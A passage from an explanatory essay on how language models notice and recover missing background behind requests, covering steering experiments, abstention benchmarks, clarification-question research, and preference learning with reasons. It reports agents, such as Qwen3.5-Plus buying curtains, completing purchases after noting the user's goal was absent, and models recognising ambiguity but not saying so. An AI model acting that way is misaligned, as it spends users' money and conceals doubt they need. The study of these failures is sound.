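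They found one feature that was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. The first responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the second to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*. The second feature was also active more often for the titles of 283 songs released after the models' cutoff.

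The features affect what the models do. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the 2B model, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a well-known player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

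Anthropic's 2025 circuit research supports the same conclusion. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal. Summarising the same research in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) add that a hallucination can result when this suppression misfires. For instance, a model might recognise a name, stop refusing, and invent a fact it never learned.

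This may be a problem for goal explanations. If familiar words can suppress a refusal the way familiar names do, "quiet night" would suppress it too. The experiments didn't test this, since they used names and questions of fact. Ferrando and colleagues caution that their findings may be specific to recalling facts and don't imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

### Whether ambiguity and ignorance share a mechanism

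Mira's sentence is ambiguous, and it also depends on facts the model doesn't have. Itai and colleagues investigated whether models handle these two problems the same way. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in one place. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" becomes ambiguous without the year, because there is more than one film with that title. "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" becomes unanswerable after changing the title to *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. A third set of pairs contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones.

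For each set, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over 64 questions on which it should abstain, and subtracted the average for their 64 partners:

abstention direction = average activity (should abstain) − average activity (should answer)

They scaled this difference to a standard length, then added it to or subtracted it from Qwen3-4B's activity while the model answered new questions. Adding the ambiguity direction could make the model respond with a request for clarification. For example, without the added direction, the model gave a confident but wrong answer to a question about when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. With the direction added, it responded with a question about which bill the user meant.

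The directions for ambiguity and ignorance overlapped only slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.163 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score 0). Random directions typically scored within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is probably not due to chance. Subtracting the ambiguity direction also made the model abstain less on questions about invented names. Changing the ignorance direction affected both ambiguous questions and harmful requests, but changing the ambiguity direction hardly affected harmful requests.

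So ambiguity and ignorance seem to share part of a mechanism, and training a model to admit ignorance might help only a little with ambiguity. The model's activity in its middle layers also separated invented names from real ones fairly well, but ambiguous questions from clear ones much less well. Itai and colleagues suggest this is because the ambiguous questions were worded so much like the clear ones. Earlier work they cite found a signal for ambiguity concentrated in a few neurons, so their measure may have missed it. They tested only two models, with three and four billion weights.

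### Reasoning and abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are worse than other models at noticing a missing premise. Their benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false assumption, and some leave out a necessary detail. In one of their examples, the model is asked how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but isn't told the dog's weight.

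The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often invented the missing details, and gave definite answers even when their written reasoning had expressed doubt. Longer reasoning made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally made them abstain even less. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones from the same family.

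The likely cause is what the training rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers published versions from successive training stages. The stage that rewarded answers a program could check made abstention worse. In such training, a model gets no reward for pointing out that the dog's weight is missing, unless the developer has included questions for which that is the right answer.

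Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tried a reward that favoured correct outcomes, including abstention where appropriate, and penalised any reasoning after the model had established whether information was missing. They chose this because they had noticed that reasoning models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept reasoning. People don't seem to do this. In an online experiment, 83 participants spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

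Training with this reward raised abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter, without much loss on answerable questions. This suggests that reasoning itself isn't the obstacle. But the four models each had only four to eight billion weights, and the training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. We don't know whether the improvement would carry over to a message from a theatre manager.

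*AbstentionBench* is also from 2025, so its exact rates don't describe current models. More recent products still differ widely in how often they decline to answer, as the AA-Omniscience results showed. In many AbstentionBench questions, the gap is also easy to find once someone looks. Anyone who tries to calculate the dog's dose will see that they need its weight, but trying to close a bar doesn't teach anyone what "quiet night" means there.

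### Noticing a gap and acting anyway

A model may spot a gap and still not act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved, but don't abstain when it can't.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared how often models recognise ambiguity with how often they ask about it. They gave ten models, up to GPT-4.1, 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most of the models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous. But when asked to answer the questions, even the models that requested clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

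The 60% to 80% figure overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. A model that labelled 70% of all questions ambiguous at random would also score 70%. The 5% figure may be lower than it would be in normal use, because the task was to answer. Even so, the difference is probably too large for these two effects to explain, and the models' direct answers gave users almost no sign of doubt.

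Su and Cardie also gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages, which made the answers more accurate but further reduced the number of clarifying questions. Adding documents to the context may therefore make a model less likely to mention what the documents leave out.

These were questions with short answers. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested models that take actions, including in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They stopped each task partway through and replaced the customer's request with "xxxx". The model could still see the current page and the earlier clicks. The instructions explicitly allowed it to ask a question instead of acting. These are the results for the shop:

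| Model | Acted | Asked about the task | Actions in which the model acknowledged that the goal was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96.0% | 3.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 92.6% | 0.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.2% | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.1% | 0.0% | 48.5% |

In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus had just selected grey on a page for curtains. It wrote that the user's goal was "not explicitly stated". With no evidence of the user's taste except its own click, it then reasoned that it must have chosen grey because the user wanted grey, and bought the curtains.

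The last column doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was less aware of the problem than DeepSeek's model. GPT-5.6 Sol returned a median of 106 characters of analysis and DeepSeek's model returned more than 3,000, which gave DeepSeek's model far more room to mention the missing goal. Liu and colleagues also point out that what a model writes isn't a direct record of what it has registered.

One could defend some of these actions. The earlier clicks came from sessions in which the request was still visible, so they are evidence of what the customer wanted, and browsing a little further would be harmless. But buying is hard to justify when the model could easily ask first. Liu and colleagues found that models acted most readily when the next step looked obvious. In a simulated household, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested a particular next step, compared with 28.9%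 when the model still had to make a choice.

They suggest that training on recorded sessions may be partly responsible. A model can often predict the next recorded click from the previous ones without using the request. In seven models they trained on such sessions, attention to the request declined overall during training, while attention to the current page or scene increased. If an agent can finish a purchase without knowing the goal, a reason attached to the goal may also have little influence on the agent.

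### Asking the model to name what is missing

Since models notice more than they volunteer, a builder can ask about gaps in a separate step. The simplest question is whether the model has enough information, but Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, argue that it is better to ask what is missing. A specific claim can be checked, and it also tells the system what to look for. Their method, called Identify-then-Verify, has four steps:

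1. Ask a model five times what information is missing, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Convert the answers into vectors, which represent their meaning as lists of numbers, and choose the answer with the highest average similarity to the others.
3. Ask a model in a new request whether the text really lacks that information.
4. If the checker finds the information, treat the text as sufficient. If it doesn't, report the gap.

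The repetition matters because a single answer is unreliable. When Jain and Garimella asked how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, the model judged the text sufficient in one run and insufficient in another. The separate check catches cases where the model reports gaps that don't exist.

The builder can adapt the method to Mira's visit. The text is the speaker's message and the calendar, and the decision is whether to accept Wednesday's dinner with her. The builder asks, "What would someone need to know, beyond this text, to decide?" Suppose the builder gets five answers about what the assistant doesn't know. Three are, in different words, whether the speaker wants to see Mira. The fourth is who Mira is, and the fifth is when the dinner starts.

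Suppose also that the three similar answers have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, 0.5 to the answer about Mira's identity and 0.2 to the one about the time, and that those last two have a similarity of 0.2 to each other. Each of the three then averages (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 4, or 0.575. The answer about identity averages 0.425 and the one about time 0.2. The method selects one of the three, and the checker finds nothing in the text about the speaker's wishes, so the system reports that it has no information about whether the speaker wants to see Mira. If the calendar contained the note "skip the group dinner, Mira will be there", the checker would find it, and the assistant could decline.

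The result depends on how strict the checker is. A lenient one might infer from the empty Thursdays that the speaker wants to see Mira, and report that nothing is missing. Jain and Garimella's checker made a similar mistake when it inferred from a list of railway operators in the Australian state of Victoria that the operators owned the lines, although the passage didn't identify the owners. The checker should accept only what the text states about private facts and tastes, but be lenient about common knowledge. Otherwise it will report missing background when a text doesn't explain that snow slows traffic.

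Jain and Garimella tested the method on questions about passages. On BBC articles, it judged correctly whether the passage was sufficient 79% of the time, compared with 67% for the better of two simpler methods. On two other datasets, it did much worse than simply asking whether the passage was sufficient. In one of these, FaithEval, every passage tested lacked the required information, so a stricter checker was bound to do better. It raised the method's accuracy from 58% to 90%, but that doesn't show how often it would wrongly judge a sufficient passage insufficient on other datasets.

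Choosing the most typical answer can miss unusual reasons. If four runs name an ordinary gap and one names the gap that matters, the method discards that one. When a mistake would be serious, checking all five answers is safer.

The method can sometimes work despite a hidden gap. None of the five answers is likely to question the meaning of "quiet night", but if the builder asks what the assistant needs to know before it gives an usher Friday off, some may mention the number of tickets sold. A lenient checker would take "quiet night" to mean that the number is low. If the checker is strict, it would mark the number as missing from the text, and the assistant could then look it up. The assistant would do the same at the Alma, where the phrase has its usual meaning, so this is still general caution, which is consistent with the argument.

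### How much to rely on the model's report

A model's report that background is missing deserves attention, especially if it names the missing fact. The lack of a report is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 messages rely on a premise the model lacks, and that half of these gaps are visible to the model. The model reports 70% of the visible gaps. It also reports a gap in 10% of the messages that have none, and in 10% of the messages with hidden gaps, since those give it no signal.

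The model then reports seven visible gaps, one hidden gap and eight gaps that don't exist. Half of its reports are right, so a report raises the chance of a gap from 20% to 50%. Of the 84 messages for which it reports nothing, 12 have gaps, or about 14%. If the model reported every visible gap, that share would fall only to about 11%, because nine of the ten hidden gaps would remain.

Instructions can improve a model's reports of missing background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention, although they doubted that it made models better at reasoning about uncertainty. Permission to ask wasn't enough for the shopping agents, so a builder shouldn't rely on the model doing the task to decide when to stop. The builder can use a separate request to ask a model what is missing, and ordinary code to block the purchase or calendar change until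 someone has supplied it.

This arrangement would have stopped the order for the grey curtains if the model's response to the separate request had identified the missing goal, but it would not help the theatre if the response identified no gap. For decisions that are expensive or hard to undo, the system should therefore confirm the premise with the person or a current record even when the response identifies none.

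## Getting the missing premise from the person

When a system finds that a premise may be missing, the simplest remedy is usually to ask the person who left it out. But questions interrupt people, and an assistant that asks about everything saves them no work.

### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant should ask when the expected loss from acting on the likeliest reading is greater than the cost of the question:

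ask if p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the most likely reading is wrong, L is the loss if the assistant acts on that reading and it is wrong, and c is the loss from asking, in the same units as L.

In the example of the invitation to dinner with Mira on Wednesday, the speaker most likely wants to see her, so the assistant would accept. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the speaker wants to avoid her, in which case accepting would do 20 units of harm, while asking does 1 unit of harm. The expected harm from accepting is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, which is more than the harm from asking, so the assistant should ask. A model that wrongly puts the chance at 1% would apply the same rule correctly but get an expected harm of 0.2 units, and so accept without asking.

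Over 100 invitations like this one, asking every time would lead to a total loss of 100 units, compared with 200 for accepting every time. The ten speakers who wanted to avoid their visitor would bear all of that 200-unit loss.

A rough estimate of p is enough. With these numbers, asking is the better choice whenever p is above 1/20, or 5%. If the harm from the mistake were 200 instead of 20, the threshold would drop to 0.5%, and even the model that puts the chance at 1% would ask.

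The rule works only if the answer will settle the matter. If the answer has only a 30% chance of doing so, the question prevents 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units of expected loss and isn't worth asking. The rule also works only if the assistant would otherwise act on the most likely reading, but there may be a safer choice. If wrongly declining the dinner would mean a loss of only 1 unit, because the speaker will see Mira on Thursday anyway, then declining without asking has an expected loss of 0.9, slightly less than the loss from asking.

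### Estimating the chance of an unusual reading

Comparing several models can avoid reliance on a single model's estimate. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) had five language models answer the same request, grouped the answers by meaning, and calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. If all five agree, the entropy is zero. If one disagrees, it is about 0.5 (using natural logarithms). This is above the method's threshold of 0.45, so the request is flagged as needing a clarifying question.

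This works poorly when the models share a prior. All five have probably learned that people keep evenings free to see visitors, so all five would accept the dinner and the entropy would be zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that answers can be consistent while essential information is missing, so they have another model look for gaps in the request itself and a further model settle cases where the two signals conflict. They used the resulting labels to train a model to decide when to ask. On one test set, it decided correctly 79.6% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a model trained on labels from disagreement alone.

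A builder whose system is already in use can also estimate p by counting corrections. If speakers have reversed eight of the last 100 acceptances of this kind, p is at least about 8%. It may be higher, since some people will go to the dinner without correcting the system.

### How rarely models ask

Models seldom ask a clarifying question, even when people think one is needed. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, built the benchmark VagueBench from 4,930 detailed requests to a commercial assistant. They removed information from each request, so they knew what was missing. In one example, the original request is for a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 a person and preferably with a private room. The vague version is "Palo Alto Japanese food".

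Each request has one vague version that hides only what the person wants done, and another that also hides most of the details. Two graduate students compared 100 vague requests with the complete originals. Each judged that a clarifying question was needed for at least 96% of the first kind and all of the second.

The researchers then tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None asked a question in more than 11% of cases. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B, on which they also tried two remedies:

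| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked when the task was hidden | Asked when task and details were hidden | Asked when nothing was hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Encouraged to ask by a system prompt | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The system prompt made the model ask more often, but it asked about as often when no premise was missing as when one was. Training taught it to tell these two cases apart.

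During training, a stronger model that could see the hidden information proposed several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answered them. The researchers scored each question on how much hidden information it recovered immediately and how well the conversation could go from there, and they deducted points for every extra turn. The model being trained learned to prefer questions that scored above the average for that point.

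The deduction has the same role as c in the rule for asking, but nothing in the score corresponds to L. Each hidden item counts the same, so missing someone's preference for bullet points lowers the score as much as missing their allergy.

The comparison with people also exaggerates the models' failure somewhat. The students could see the complete request, including the missing details, which made it easier to tell that a question was needed. Someone who saw only "Palo Alto Japanese food" might just have listed a few restaurants. But this can hardly explain a gap between 96% and 2%.

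It is less clear how much the training would help with goal explanations. VagueBench removes details that people could have put in the request, such as a budget. The message about Mira already has an action, a time and a reason, so the trained model might treat it as complete. On AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions not used in training, the trained Qwen model asked about only 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues say their gains are probably an upper bound because the simulated user answered every relevant question truthfully and never lost patience.

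### Asking for a premise instead of a verdict

If an assistant asks "Shall I accept dinner with Mira on Wednesday?" and the person says no, the assistant knows what to do about Wednesday but not why. The person may want to avoid Mira, or may just be tired. When someone suggests lunch with Mira on Saturday, the assistant has to ask again.

The question "Are you hoping to see Mira this month, or would you rather not run into her?" asks the person for a premise. The answer covers what to do on Wednesday and Saturday, and whether to turn down a theatre ticket for Thursday. At 1 unit per question, asking for the premise uses 1 unit, instead of the 3 needed to ask for a verdict on each day.

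The best wording depends on the kind of gap:

| Kind of gap | Poor question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Published specialist knowledge | Is white wood glue all right instead? | If hide glue is out of stock, what does a substitute have to do when you take the top off? |
| Unpublished practice | Should I close the bar? | What is different about a "quiet night" at your theatre? |
| Private fact | Shall I wake you at six? | How much snow does it take to delay your journey? |
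| Personal taste | Who is Mira? | Are you hoping to see Mira, or would you rather not run into her? |
| Recent event | Is supplier C acceptable? | What did the court decide, and which contract wording does it affect? |

The table has no row for common knowledge because the assistant shouldn't ask about it. Someone who has to explain that snow slows traffic will soon stop giving reasons. The assistant can often look up published knowledge and recent events, so it should ask about them only if a search fails or the person is a better source.

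"Who is Mira?" is a poor question because the answer may not settle whether the assistant should accept. A builder can test a question by writing down the likely answers and checking whether they lead to different decisions.

The wording should also make an unusual answer as easy to give as a usual one. If the assistant asks "You'd like to see Mira, wouldn't you?", a speaker who does can just say yes, but one who wants to avoid her has to contradict the assistant and perhaps explain. The version in the table names both readings. Adding "or is it something else?" leaves room for a reason the model hasn't thought of.

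Asking for a verdict is sometimes better than asking for the premise. If there will be only one decision, the assistant won't need the premise again. The speaker may also prefer not to discuss Mira with an assistant. When the assistant does ask for a premise, it needs only the one that settles its decisions. It has to know that the speaker wants to avoid Mira, but not what happened between them.

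### Learning from choices

Some people can't explain their reasons when asked. Someone might ask an assistant to choose photographs for a hallway "because I want it to feel right" and be unable to say what makes a photograph feel right. They can still choose between two photographs.

The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a reward, r, and assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher one:

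P(person chooses A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability that the person chooses A is 50% if the rewards are equal and about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the person's choices.

A choice between two photographs is hard to interpret because they differ in many ways. If someone picks a misty harbour over a sunny street, they may like mist, water, dull colours or the absence of people. Even a partial reason, such as "because it's calmer", can rule out some of these explanations.

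### Adding a reason to each choice

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that uses such reasons. In the main test, a simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training examples for each task, the larger cube always has the same colour. A reward model that scores red above blue can therefore fit every choice in a task where the larger cube is red, but it will score the wrong cube higher when the colours are swapped.

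ReCouPLe represents what the robot did, the task and the reason as lists of numbers. The reward is

r = φ · θ

where φ represents the robot's movements and the scene, θ represents the task description, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If ψ represents the reason, the method splits the reward into two parts:

part explained by the reason = (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / (ψ · ψ)

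remainder = r − part explained by the reason

Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first for size and the second for redness. Let θ be (1, 1) and let the reason "the cube is larger" be (1, 0). Picking up a large red cube is (2, 3) and picking up a small blue one is (1, 0). Their rewards are 5 and 1, so the model prefers the large cube, as it should. But the reason accounts for only 1 of the 4 points between them. The other 3 come from colour. If we swap the colours, the large blue cube is (2, 0) and the small red one is (1, 3). The rewards are now 2 and 4, so the model prefers the small cube.

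ReCouPLe corrects this in training by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the part explained by the reason, so that this part alone has to account for the choice. One version also adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the remainders, here 3² = 9. The model can reduce this penalty only by giving colour less influence. Another version requires only that the reason explain more of the difference than the remainder does, which suits choices that several reasons might explain.

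In a two-task test with camera images, a reward model trained on choices alone preferred the correct cube in 17% of cases for picking up and 67% for pushing once the colours were swapped. Training the model to predict the reason as well gave 29% and 81%, while the stricter version of ReCouPLe reached 71% and 99%. In a separate test without images, a model given reasons for only a quarter of the choices reached 78% accuracy for picking up, compared with 54% for a model trained on that one task without reasons.

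The researchers generated these reasons themselves rather than collecting them from people giving feedback, and in the cube test every reason was that the cube was larger. All the tests were simulations. The results show that a clear and correct reason can stop a model from learning a false one, but not how well the method works with the reasons people actually give.

### What the encoder misses

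In ReCouPLe, a person's reason affects the reward only through ψ, a list of numbers produced by the encoder of T5. T5 is a pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed, so the background theory used to interpret the reason is whatever T5 learned in training.

In the formula, ψ · θ is zero when T5 has learned no connection between a reason and a task. The part of the reward explained by the reason is then also zero whatever the robot does, so giving the reason has no effect. In practice the product is rarely exactly zero, and training can enlarge a small effect by adjusting φ. But φ is learned from choices, so those choices have to supply anything missing from the encoder's version of the reason.

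A misleading encoding can be worse than an empty one. Suppose the manager of the Rex, the theatre where a "quiet night" means a performance with softer sound, chooses between staffing plans and gives that phrase as the reason. T5 produces the same ψ as it would if the manager meant a night with few customers. If ψ mostly represents low attendance, a reward that depends on noise falls into the remainder, and the penalty that removed the influence of colour now reduces the influence of noise. Hwang and colleagues did not test reasons that use words in an unusual sense. Training with 16 different wordings of the cube reason slightly improved accuracy on one task, but all 16 used words in their ordinary sense.

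### Having a language model mark what matters

A related method relies on pretrained knowledge even more. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm from demonstrations, each with a short instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". (IRL is inverse reinforcement learning, working out a reward from someone's behaviour.) The language model GPT-4o marked which of 19 numbers describing the scene mattered for the instruction. In training, the researchers randomly changed the other numbers one at a time and penalised the reward model if its output changed.

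In ReCouPLe the person names the feature that matters, whereas in Masked IRL the language model infers it from an instruction that may contain no reason. This inference saves the person effort and reduced the number of demonstrations needed. The method without marks needed 4.7 times as many on average to perform as well. But the language model's marks are sometimes wrong, so deleting the unmarked numbers worked badly, and the penalty was less affected by the errors.

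Masked IRL can also use behaviour to complete a vague instruction. If someone says only "Stay away" while guiding the arm in a curve, GPT-5 compares the curve with the shortest path and infers what the arm was avoiding. Its suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. This is a useful way to recover a premise without asking the person, but the prompt tells GPT-5 to choose among the table, the laptop and the human. If the person is steering around a draught from the window, the correct answer isn't one of the options, and the model may name whichever object the curve avoids.

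### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Comparisons take effort too, so a system should choose the ones it will learn most from. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that has already seen someone demonstrate a task. People can't attend to everything at once, so a demonstration may teach the robot to avoid a laptop but teach it little about how far to stay from a person.

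The reward in this study is a weighted sum of features, such as distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. Before asking anything, the robot sorts the features into three groups and sets its prior for each weight accordingly:

- If the demonstrations taught a feature well, it keeps the weight it learned.
- If a feature matters but the demonstrations taught it poorly, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally likely.
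- If a feature seems irrelevant, it assumes that the weight is close to zero.

The robot then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. It picks the pair whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Nearly all of the uncertainty is now about the poorly taught features, so most comparisons concern them.

In simulation, this informed prior gave rewards 13.0% higher than the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten. The researchers then tested it with 12 people, who made ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robot used the informed prior and whether it told participants which feature it was uncertain about and asked them to focus on it. The prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both worked best. Explanations also reduced participants'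 reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale.

The study shows that telling people why a system is asking helps. It provides little evidence about learning unusual goals, because the researchers gave all the participants the same four objectives, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop, and gave the robot the correct sorting of features. Some participants disliked focusing on one feature, and one wasn't sure how much weight to give it against the others. The simulations showed a similar problem when the demonstrations had taught only one feature poorly. Explanations helped for the first few comparisons, but the reward then fell because the answers didn't include information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

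### A person with an unusual feature

Outside the user study, the robot has to identify the irrelevant features itself, using a language model. It asks GPT-5.2 whether a "typical human" would consider the feature necessary, with instructions to answer no if this is unclear. It asks ten times and uses the majority answer.

Suppose the apple on the table is a wax one that the owner's daughter made, and a hot mug could soften it. GPT-5.2 is told only that there is an apple, so it would probably answer all ten times that distance to the apple is irrelevant. The prior then keeps the weight on that distance near zero, about as tightly as it constrains the weights that the demonstrations taught well. If that means a standard deviation of 0.2, and the owner's true weight is 0.6, the prior makes the true weight about 90 times less likely than zero.

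The owner's answers could still overcome this, but the robot has little reason to ask about a feature it is already sure of. If it tells her to focus on distance to the laptop, her answers can't help at all, because the formula for learning from them then includes only the features the robot has asked about. She could choose the path further from the apple ten times in a row without changing the weight on distance to the apple.

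A builder could easily improve the prompt by describing the apple or asking the owner whether anything on the table needs special care. The builder could also reserve a few comparisons for features that the language model labels irrelevant.

### Reasons that a model suggests

A system can suggest reasons and let the person correct them, instead of asking for one. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used a language model to write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs of films or moral dilemmas. The model then condensed the reasons into ten dimensions for each subject, including emotional depth, humour and suspense for films. The researchers scored each option on each dimension, so the reward model can learn how much someone cares about suspense instead of fitting thousands of unnamed numbers.

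They tested this on 450 people who chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Everyone made 20 choices. Some participants saw three suggested preferences after each choice, which they could either keep or remove. Others could regrade the suggestions on a five-point scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The table shows the change in the share of choices that the model predicted correctly, in percentage points:

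| Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding the option to keep or remove suggestions | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding the option to regrade suggestions | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The 0.7-point fall is too small to distinguish from no change, but participants who kept or removed suggestions about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one that ignored their edits. A person's approval of a list of reasons is therefore weak evidence that the reasons predict what they will choose. Participants may have accepted suggestions because the suggestions sounded plausible, or preferred the summary because they helped write it.

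### Whether the list can contain an unusual reason

The dimensions come from reasons that are plausible according to a language model, so they describe what typical people might care about. They may still be enough for someone who is unusual only in how they combine common preferences. Ten dimensions with five grades each allow almost ten million profiles, and few people may share the profile of someone who loves slow, humourless science fiction.

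The ten dimensions aren't enough if the person's reason lies outside them. Suppose someone chooses films because they are set in the fishing port where she grew up. None of the dimensions is about ports. If many of those films are sad, the model will suggest that she loves emotional depth and predict that she wants to watch a sad film set in Paris.

Editing lets her reject that suggestion. In the version where people keep or remove suggestions, a removed one counts as zero in an average, which pulls the model's estimate for emotional depth towards indifference. This may stop the model from recommending the film set in Paris, but it doesn't help the model find another film about the port. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe no way for participants to add a dimension, so she can't use editing to supply the right reason.

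A builder could add an empty line for "my reason is something else", and show it before the suggestions so that the suggestions don't influence the answer. If she writes "it's set where I grew up", she still has to name the port. Once she has, a language model could score the films by whether they take place there, and she could correct the scores for films she knows.

Even this wouldn't work for every reason a person might have. If she chooses films her brother worked on as a sound engineer, the descriptions the researchers used wouldn't help, because they list the director and leading actors but not the sound crew. The system would need a list of her brother's films, from her or from a database of film credits.

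## Supplying knowledge through documents, search, memory and training

A list of the films the woman's brother worked on could reach a model in four ways. She could paste the list into her request. The system could search a database of film credits. The system could also save a note when she first mentions her brother, and read it whenever she asks for a film. Or a developer could train the model further on film credits. The first three methods put text into the model's context, whereas further training changes its weights.

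| Route | Can supply | Can't supply | Cost and delay | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Anything written down, including one workshop's glue mixture | Tacit skill, or facts nobody thought to include | Someone has to find the text, and the model reads it with every request | The company that runs the model receives the text |
| Search | Published specialist knowledge, recent events | Private facts, tastes, unpublished practice | A charge and a delay for each search | The search terms may reveal someone's plans |
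| Stored notes | Private facts and tastes that the person has revealed | Anything they haven't mentioned, or that has changed since | Cheap to save, but someone has to keep the notes current | A lasting record, which may surface in an answer meant for someone else |
| Further training | A large, stable body of knowledge, such as a trade's manuals | Last week's events, or a single fact reliably | Each update needs new examples, computing and testing | Hard to delete from the weights, and other users may draw it out |

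For some gaps, it is obvious how to supply the missing knowledge. The Rex theatre can add a line explaining "quiet night" to its assistant's instructions. A search should find the court's ruling, but a search for Mira will find other people with that name, so the assistant should save a note about her visit once the speaker has explained it. Many requests need more than one of these methods. The procurement assistant can find the ruling by searching, but it has to get the company's contracts from the company's files.

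### Deciding whether to search

Search costs money and slows the answer, so chat services don't run a search for every message. According to the Tow Center's analysis of chatbots that denied Maduro's capture, published by CJR, automated routing systems decide which tools to switch on based on signals in the request and its context. The companies don't disclose how this works. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question about Maduro as "likely fraud", so the model used less computation on it and may have answered from old data. Wired had called such errors expected behaviour. The Tow Center disagreed, arguing that a product advertised as having live search is defective if it doesn't search when asked a plain question about the news.

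In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a router that decides from the user's question alone whether past conversations are worth consulting. If they are, the system converts the question and the stored passages into vectors and retrieves the three passages most similar to the question.

A router like this can search when the gap is visible, as with "last month's ruling", but nothing prompts it to search when the gap is hidden, as with the changed postal deadline.

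A builder can reduce this risk with a fixed rule, such as requiring the assistant to search before it acts on a reason that mentions a ruling, a price, a deadline or an official requirement. The rule for asking questions also applies to searches, but searching is usually less disruptive than interrupting someone, so it is worthwhile even when a mistake is less likely.

The search terms also matter. A search for "late-delivery clause ruling" may return mostly commentary on the older ruling. The assistant would then find several sources that confirm its mistake. Adding last month's date to the search makes this less likely.

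### Whether the context is sufficient

A search can return pages on the right subject that lack the fact needed for a decision. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this. Context is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If we add that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

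The test doesn't require the correct answer, so a system can run it while in use. When Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example, its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

For a goal explanation, Q should be the decision the assistant faces. The message about Mira is sufficient for "Should I leave Thursday evening empty?" but not for "Should I accept dinner with her on Wednesday?" The test does not check whether the context is true. A leaflet with the old postmark rule is sufficient context for deciding when to post the application, but following it could make the applicant miss the deadline. The system has to check a document's date and source separately.

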